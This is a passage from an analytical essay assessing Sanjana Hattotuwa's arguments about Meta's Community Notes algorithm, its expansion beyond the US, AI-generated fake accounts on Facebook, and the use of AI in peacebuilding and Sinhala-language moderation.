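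His defence of fact-checkers is also in tension with his view that campaigns no longer need to lie, and he told Samaraweera that fact-checking is "ineffective against feelings". Readers could at least learn from a note that 40 pages had posted the same text on the same day. He sees some use for notes, but only alongside professional fact-checking.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful or not. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide everything, so the software looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful. X has published its model, and Meta started from the same code. In its basic form the model predicts each rating by adding four numbers:

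predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Contributors aren't asked about their politics. The software chooses the viewpoint and quality values that best reproduce all past ratings, so two people who keep disagreeing end up with opposite viewpoints. It also penalises large values, more heavily for quality than for viewpoint. As a result, only approval that viewpoint can't explain raises a note's quality value. In X's published version, a note normally appears once its quality reaches 0.40.

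Suppose contributors belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, everyone is equally generous, and the overall mean is 0.4. If 90 per cent of each camp finds a note helpful, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint. Leaving out the penalty for simplicity, the note's quality is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it appears.

If everyone in the first camp finds a note helpful but only 20 per cent of the second camp does, the model fits these ratings with a quality of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the first camp and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the second. The note stays hidden, and would even if the first camp supplied 90 of every 100 raters, making 92 per cent of all ratings favourable.

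### When the majority agrees

In November 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, how to decide which countries to exclude when expanding Community Notes abroad. Hattotuwa answered the Board's call for comments with his *Submission to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), dated 7 December. He argued that the Community Notes algorithm "requires polarisation to function" and so fails in societies where rival parties agree on targeting a minority.

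The published model doesn't support this. If all contributors share one viewpoint, viewpoint can't explain differences in their ratings, and a note that 90 per cent of them like still has a quality of 0.5. Notes would still appear, but without the cross-viewpoint check, so the system would work much like a majority vote.

This may be worse for minorities than a system that publishes nothing. In an invented example with 1,000 Sri Lankan raters, 450 support one mainly Sinhalese party, 450 support its rival and 100 are Muslims. Most notes divide the two parties, so the software treats party loyalty as the viewpoint and places the Muslim raters near the middle. If 90 per cent of each party's supporters and no Muslims then rate a note repeating the sterilisation rumour favourably, it has 810 favourable ratings out of 1,000. Its quality is 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41, and it appears. A few more sceptics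 would keep the note hidden, but the Oversight Board describes the same danger in its opinion of March 2026, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, where it says that a prejudice shared by two rival groups can serve as the "bridge" between them. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of this from X in India, which the Board considered limited but plausible enough to take seriously.

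Hattotuwa's warning about minorities therefore still holds, although he has the mechanism partly wrong. He may be right about the mechanism in Meta's version, because Meta listed the ability to achieve "the disagreement required for consensus" as a factor in choosing countries. If Meta requires favourable ratings from people who usually disagree, a uniform population might get no notes at all. Outsiders can't tell whether this would happen, because Meta has not disclosed its threshold. Experts told the Oversight Board that the algorithm could also track several divisions at once, which would help if enough members of the minority took part.

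### What Hattotuwa asked the Board to do

Hattotuwa's main objection was that Meta asked which countries to exclude, when in his view it should have had to show that each country could safely be included. He has a good case, because under the UN principles that Meta says it follows, companies should assess harm before they act. Meta told the Board that it had prepared for the US launch by reviewing academic studies, but did not indicate that any of this work looked at human rights harms.

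He also thinks Meta is wrong to treat a lack of press freedom, one of its listed risk factors, as a reason to withhold notes. He sees it as a reason to keep professional fact-checkers, since a crowd under an authoritarian government will tend to repeat the official line. The Oversight Board cites a different argument from Cubalex's submission, that notes could help people under repressive governments publish what the official media leave out. This depends on Meta being able to keep contributors anonymous.

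Hattotuwa considers language the decisive factor, though Meta left it off its list. A note needs enough raters who can read it, and he expects Sinhala, Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya to have too few. Posts that mix languages, as Ethiopian posts may do with Amharic, Oromo and English, need raters who understand all of them.

He doesn't say how many raters would be enough, but US figures allow a rough estimate of how many Sri Lanka might have. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that about 1.4 million American contributors had produced some 50,000 published notes in a year and a half. At the same rate per inhabitant, Sri Lanka would have around 86,000 contributors and between five and six published notes a day across all its languages, too few to help much during a week of rioting.

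Hattotuwa wants more professional review during wars and ethnic violence, because raters may be taking sides and local organisations can recognise a threat that looks harmless to an outsider. He worries that Community Notes would displace the partners who give Meta early warning. Here he conflates two programmes. Meta consults its "trusted partners" about posts that may lead to violence separately from its fact-checking programme, and says it still does.

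Hattotuwa asked the Board to recommend that Meta suspend the expansion until it had published a human rights assessment for each country. He proposed minimum conditions for entering a market:

- enough contributors in the local languages
- agreement on notes before a false post goes viral
- independent confirmation that notes reach a substantial share of misleading posts
- evidence that the system does not disadvantage minorities

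These are sensible things to measure, but he didn't set a figure for any of them. He also wanted Meta to disclose results by country and language every quarter, along with its internal research.

A central part of his case is a study that he says Meta commissioned in 2023 and never published. He writes that it found fact-checking partnerships far better value for money than algorithmic measures alone. He names no document or informant, so readers cannot check the claim.

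He also calls Meta's 2021 human rights policy "binding". The policy is a public promise that Meta wrote and can change, and the UN principles behind it are voluntary. It binds Meta in the sense that the Oversight Board judges the company against it and critics can cite any breach. By contrast, Meta's November 2026 commitments to the European Commission are legally binding.

### How well notes work

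Notes seem to work when they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note on X cut later reposts of a false post by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes on X about Covid-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. The Oversight Board cites research in which people trusted notes more than fact-checkers' warnings.

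But most notes never appear, and those that do tend to be late. In one study that the Board cites, X published 8.3 per cent of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6 per cent. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced a post's total reposts by only about 12 per cent, because so much sharing happens before the note appears. During the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts on X, and one of those posts received a note.

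Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes covered 3 per cent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. This figure leaves out any false posts that notes caught and the site missed. The Board has found that fact-checkers, too, never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. Cutting fact-checkers' funding could also make notes worse, because notes rely on their work. One study found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source that notes cite.

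This evidence supports using both systems, as Hattotuwa and most of those who commented to the Board proposed. But it comes mostly from X and provides little information about languages like Sinhala.

### The Board's advice and Meta's response

The Oversight Board published its opinion on 26 March 2026 and neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, so Hattotuwa did not get the suspension he wanted. Meta had not asked whether notes should replace fact-checkers, and the Board made no recommendation on that question, so he did not get a call to restore fact-checking in the US either.

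He had more success with the conditions. The Board cited him on the need for enough contributors in each language and advised Meta to delay where it could not meet that need. It recommended leaving out countries in crisis or protracted conflict and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also recommended leaving out countries with repressive governments until Meta could show that it protected contributors' identities. For all these countries, the Board in effect put the burden of proof on Meta. It named no countries, but Sri Lanka would have trouble qualifying because it has networks of coordinated pages and several overlapping ethnic and religious divisions, and Sinhala was not among the six languages in which the system then worked.

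In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June, Meta replied that it would implement the advice "in part". The Board had asked to see, every six months, Meta's criteria for choosing countries. Meta agreed to keep the Board informed and consider its criteria, but did not commit to that timetable.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists Venezuela and El Salvador among them. Both countries' governments have jailed critics. Meta is not showing the notes to the public during the test and is keeping its fact-checkers for now, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026). This limits the harm a bad note could do, but contributors still write and rate notes, so a leak of their identities could endanger them.

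*Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta has suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board and LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, have asked Meta not to let Community Notes replace fact-checkers.

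## From platforms to AI systems, 2025–2026

Meta passes some of its checking to volunteers through Community Notes. Hattotuwa also objects to Meta passing moderation to software. He calls this Meta's "shift to AI oversight" in his background note on South Asia, written for an online seminar in September 2025. In the note, he lists four "asymmetries" that he thinks make the region unusually easy to manipulate.

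The asymmetry he calls "resource discrimination" involves AI. He writes that 75 per cent of internet users live in the non-English-speaking Global South, the poorer and formerly colonised countries that he also calls the Global Majority. Platforms spend little on moderating these users' posts, and he says Meta's turn to AI has made this worse. By "cultural context blindness" he means that software misses calls for violence when Buddhist nationalists disguise them as funny memes. "Monopolistic vulnerabilities" arise where phone companies offer unlimited use of a few apps, so that people new to the internet mistake social media for the whole internet. He also lists public health disinformation as an asymmetry without explaining why, although it misleads people in rich countries too.

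Hattotuwa gives no figures for how well Meta's newer software handles South Asian languages. Sinhala reportedly had two moderators before the 2018 riots. The fair comparison is with the few people Meta would otherwise pay, and software might work faster and cover more posts than they could. Meta gave AI more of its enforcement work in 2026. To judge how well this works, Sri Lankans would need to know how many harmful Sinhala posts the software misses and how many harmless ones it removes. A worldwide average would not help them, because if one post in 500 were in Sinhala and the software got half of those wrong, its overall error rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

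Hattotuwa proposes five remedies:

- academic research on how online harm and offline autocracy interact in particular places
- compulsory disclosure of how recommendation systems work, with financial penalties for promoting violent content
- moderators who speak local languages, regional partnerships and "Global Majority aligned AI systems"
- regulation shared between companies and the state, with redress for communities that platforms have harmed through negligence
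- education that helps people recognise manipulation

Hattotuwa wants both local moderators and "Global Majority aligned" AI systems to distinguish the exploitation of ethnic divisions from the expression of real grievances. He is therefore asking for better AI moderation as well as more human reviewers. He doesn't define "Global Majority aligned", but AI researchers usually call a system aligned when it acts on the intentions or values of the people it serves.

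The note's main example of AI-made content is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Hattotuwa writes that deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos) of Pakistani officials drew over 750,000 views on X and coverage in mainstream media. He argues that such material can push nuclear powers towards "catastrophic miscalculation". He cites no source for the view count, and it doesn't show whether any general or minister believed the videos. A likelier danger is that deepfakes anger the public and make it harder for a government to back down.

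*Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from three workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, feminist advocates and others from Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. It found that deepfakes disproportionately target women and marginalised communities, and that safety procedures designed mainly for the Global North handle the harm badly. Workshops like these can explain how people experience deepfakes but can't measure how common they are.

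### Invented women on Facebook

Hattotuwa's own study of AI-generated images, published in July 2026, is mostly about money. He examined ten Facebook accounts showing women who did not exist. According to a Sinhala summary, Vikalpa's *ඔබේ ෆේස්බුක් මිතුරිය සැබෑවක්ද?* (2026) ("Is your Facebook friend real?"), the accounts published 1,706 posts and drew 890,632 reactions, about 520 per post. Sad stories in Sinhala presented the women as single, widowed, divorced or short of money. The pictures were sexual, but mild enough to get past moderation. Links in the profiles and in the first comment under a post led to adult chat, gambling and cryptocurrency sites. The operators could change where a link led without editing the post, so a check of the posts alone would miss the change.

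Five of the accounts had the same operator, according to the study. Hattotuwa found 113 groups of posts with identical captions and 676 nearly identical pairs. Popular posts reappeared on another account within minutes. He has described similar bursts of identical posts on the 2024 election pages. Accounts in Spanish, Italian and Malayalam used the same method and got more than three times as much engagement per post.

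Lanka Newspapers' *Groundbreaking Sri Lankan Research Unmasks AI-Generated Fake Women Spreading Misinformation on Facebook* (2026) presents the study as research on political and social misinformation, but the summary in Vikalpa reports little evidence of a political operation. It warns only that someone could use the accounts politically, because they already have an audience that trusts them. The warning is reasonable, since according to Hattotuwa, campaigns did something similar with gossip pages in 2024.

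The summary also argues that the scheme did not need to break any rules, since Facebook gives ordinary users no way to tell a real woman from a generated one. That doesn't follow, because rules can forbid a deception that users can't detect. Users' inability to tell the difference is a better argument for disclosure. Meta does have tools that can sometimes show where a page's managers are. *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK*, in the Sri Lankan business newspaper Daily FT, describes how BBC journalists used them to trace "Britain Today", a page with AI-generated protest footage, to Sri Lanka.

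In these cases AI made the pictures easy to produce, but Facebook supplied the audience, so Hattotuwa's criticism of amplification applies directly. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, takes a similar view of elections. It rates the risk from generative AI in Sri Lanka as moderate to high but does not think AI makes democracy fragile by itself, according to Daily FT's *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026).

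### The Bangkok lecture

Hattotuwa's fullest argument about AI concerns peacebuilding, a field he worked in before he studied Facebook. In *Lived experience over liked algorithms* (2025), a lecture he gave in Bangkok on 24 June, he began with the technology's achievements. He called VIEWS, a system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo that forecasts conflict up to three years ahead, "a genuinely remarkable achievement in pattern recognition". He also praised satellites that map underground water and a Danish Refugee Council platform that served more than 7,500 users in 90 countries before it lost its funding. He said landmine-detecting drones are 95 per cent accurate and work fifty times faster than older methods, but he didn't define "accurate". If it means that the drones miss one mine in twenty, they would speed up a survey but would not make a field safe to walk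 on.

Hattotuwa argued that an AI model can process billions of data points about ethnic tension without understanding why an insult that means nothing to outsiders carries centuries of humiliation for one community. Oral histories, rituals, and the trust that people build through kept promises and shared meals are often missing from the text that language models learn from. He considers a partial record dangerous because an AI system can make it sound complete.

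Facebook's failures in Sinhala partly support Hattotuwa. Software without data on the sterilisation rumour could not have detected the threat in a video of a padded bra. But Sri Lankans explained the rumour to journalists, and a language model can learn from those explanations, so people can fix this kind of gap in the data. Hattotuwa also makes the stronger claim that data can never fully capture lived experience. He may be right, but this limit matters more for some tasks than for others. A forecasting system can estimate the chance of violence without understanding what a community has lost, but a mediator probably needs that understanding.

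He also said that most developers of AI for peacebuilding work in Western institutions and build in Western assumptions about state power, markets and individual rights. A system trained on Western peace agreements might look for a document signed by official representatives and overlook slow reconciliation between neighbours. He contrasted this with Navajo peacemaking, in which a community meets to repair relationships rather than to punish. He didn't name an AI system that had made this mistake, so his claim is a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving a system past disputes that communities settled without a written agreement and seeing what it recommends.

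Hattotuwa cited Xinjiang in China, where facial recognition systems had "Uyghur alarm" features, to show how peace tools become surveillance tools. He said similar systems could in theory monitor a peace agreement. The example shows how a state can use the technology to persecute a minority, but the Xinjiang systems did not begin as peace tools. Conflict forecasting would illustrate his point better, because a government can use a forecast of unrest to decide where to send police as easily as mediators can use it to decide where to go.

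Hattotuwa asks peacebuilders to use AI with "technological humility". They should use it to find patterns, process information and help people communicate, he argues, but people should make the decisions about trust, risk and competing claims to justice. He wants communities that have suffered violence to help design, build and deploy the systems, beginning with their own ideas of peace and ways of settling disputes. He also wants developers to plan for the possibility that someone will use a tool for war or repression.

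Designing with affected communities is difficult because conflict divides them. Sinhalese, Tamil and Muslim Sri Lankans may disagree about what happened in the war and what a just peace requires, and a system that follows the majority could repeat its prejudices. Hattotuwa recognises that people will dispute what is true, but he proposes no way to settle these disputes. His point about political will is better supported. He said that even the clearest warning is useless unless people in power act on it, and his own think tank had sent links and screenshots to Facebook more than three years before the Kandy riots.

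### AI for activists and mediators

On his blog, Hattotuwa has also criticised what he calls "AI utopianism", in reply to an article by a writer named Prior. The article drew on *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Prior imagined a "ChatMLK", an AI adviser with democratic values that would help activists apply the lessons of earlier nonviolent movements. In Bangkok, Hattotuwa asked of such systems, "Whose democracy? Which values?" He particularly distrusts developers who profit from the military industry.

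Someone has to choose those values, but an activist could still get useful advice from a system whose developers hold a different idea of democracy. A more immediate danger is that the system could expose its users to surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) trains activists to use AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for a user. Its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human Rights Defenders* warns that corporate AI tools can surveil activists by default or because a state requires it. HRF has made security a major goal of its own tool. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab also held a workshop on AI for activists in December 2025, which the Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements* (2026) summarises.

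Hattotuwa helped design software for Sri Lanka's peace talks in 2002. He begins a blog post on the limits of AI with that software and uses Ukraine as the modern case. He describes the software more fully in *Mediation in the Age of Algorithms*, a 2025 essay for the Catalan peace institute ICIP. The talks used a one-text process, in which mediators keep a single draft and revise it after hearing each side's objections. Hattotuwa's team adapted a commercial program, Groove Virtual Office, so that participants could exchange encrypted messages in several languages, search documents and compare the parties' positions. The system also took in views from outside the formal talks, including those of Sri Lankans abroad.

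He thinks this project shows that technology is most valuable when it helps mediators manage information, hold discussions at a distance and think through scenarios. But the ceasefire collapsed, and the army defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009. The project is therefore weak evidence that such tools lead to peace, though it fits his view that they can't replace rapport, empathy and judgement at the negotiating table. He also values simpler technology such as WhatsApp, which the peacebuilding organisation Build Up used in 2021 to consult 93 women across 11 Yemeni governorates where they could not meet in person.

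In *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applied a newer method to Ukraine. Its software retrieved relevant passages from documents about a possible settlement, and a language model summarised them. The results identified territorial control and security guarantees as central to any agreement. Diplomats would already have known this, so the benefit was mainly speed. This use is close to the supporting role that Hattotuwa accepts.

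### How well AI handles Sinhala

Hattotuwa is more hopeful about AI when it makes knowledge available in Sinhala and Tamil, Sri Lanka's main languages. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents a user uploads and can turn them into a podcast. When it became available in 50 languages, including these two, in April 2025, he wrote a blog post likening it to magic. He saw potential for "intellectual capital redistribution", presumably because people who don't read English could use material written in it. By that August, the tool could also make video summaries in 80 languages, according to the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India.

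Such progress weakens any argument that AI will always handle smaller languages badly. Facebook's earlier language models had mistaken informal Sinhala for Punjabi. But a system can write good Sinhala and still give wrong information. In 2025 researchers put 18 questions to four chatbots in English, Tamil and Sinhala, and the share of false or misleading answers on electoral process ranged from 10.4 to 35.4 per cent. These figures describe the chatbots as they were in 2025, and companies have since replaced many of their models. The range also doesn't show whether the errors came from weak Sinhala or from poor information about Sri Lanka, since a chatbot with little information about the country's election rules can get them wrong in English too.

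Translation has continued to improve. In September 2026, Ada Derana's *Google Translate gets real-time two-way translation and hands-free upgrades* (2026) reported that Google's live translation supported more than 70 languages, including Tamil. For moderation, however, the useful test would be on insults, mixed spelling and rumours from Sri Lankan posts, because a system can correctly translate a slur as "brother" and still miss the threat.

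Sri Lankans are also discussing how to build such systems themselves. LIRNEasia's *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) describes a November 2026 panel in Colombo on developing language models for local languages. In February, President Dissanayake had proposed that countries in the region share language datasets, security tools and methods of evaluating AI, according to Daily FT's *Anura in New Delhi pushes for regional AI strategy* (2026). Sharing these could help produce the locally suited AI that Hattotuwa wants. But the president proposed "centrally governed" datasets, and Hattotuwa would probably want to know who governs them, given how Sri Lankan governments have used their powers over speech.

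### From platform governance to AI governance

Some of Hattotuwa's arguments about platforms apply to chatbots by analogy, though he doesn't set out a general theory of AI governance in his lecture, his essay or his South Asia note. A few foreign companies make decisions that affect Sri Lankans, who have little influence over them. These companies could also neglect Sinhala because it brings in little money, and a global accuracy score could hide poor performance in Sinhala.

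His demand for disclosure needs some changes for chatbots. Researchers can test a chatbot without special access by asking it the same questions in several languages. Measuring what Facebook's feed shows to real users is harder. Finding out what a chatbot has told other people is harder still, because the conversations are private. A chatbot could give ten thousand voters the same wrong polling date, and there would be no public post for a fact-checker to find.

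Amplification fits chatbots poorly because only the person who asked sees the answer, unless they share it. A company could still design a chatbot to hold people's attention, but critics would need separate evidence of that and of any harm it caused. Users can also try a rival chatbot more easily than they can leave a social network where their friends and customers are.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further reduce companies' control. LIRNEasia waited about a year for Facebook to give it access to CrowdTangle, but a Sri Lankan team can train an open-weight model on Sinhala text without asking its developer each time. Scammers can also run these models, so a rule that binds a large company's chatbot may do little to stop them from generating fictitious women for Facebook.

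Hattotuwa's praise for NotebookLM is also in tension with his demand that Meta show Community Notes to be safe in each country before launching it there. If Google had to meet the same standard for each language, Sinhala speakers might wait longer for a tool he admires. A sensible rule would require stricter testing for software that removes posts or answers questions about voting than for software that summarises a user's own documents.

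Hattotuwa doesn't discuss whether advanced AI systems might pursue their own goals or escape human control in his South Asia note, Bangkok lecture, mediation essay or published interview with Samaraweera. His warning about nuclear miscalculation comes closest to catastrophic risk, but it concerns people using AI to deceive other people. ICT4Peace lists a September 2026 newspaper article on extreme AI risks by Daniel Stauffacher, who also works with the foundation, but the article isn't evidence of Hattotuwa's view.
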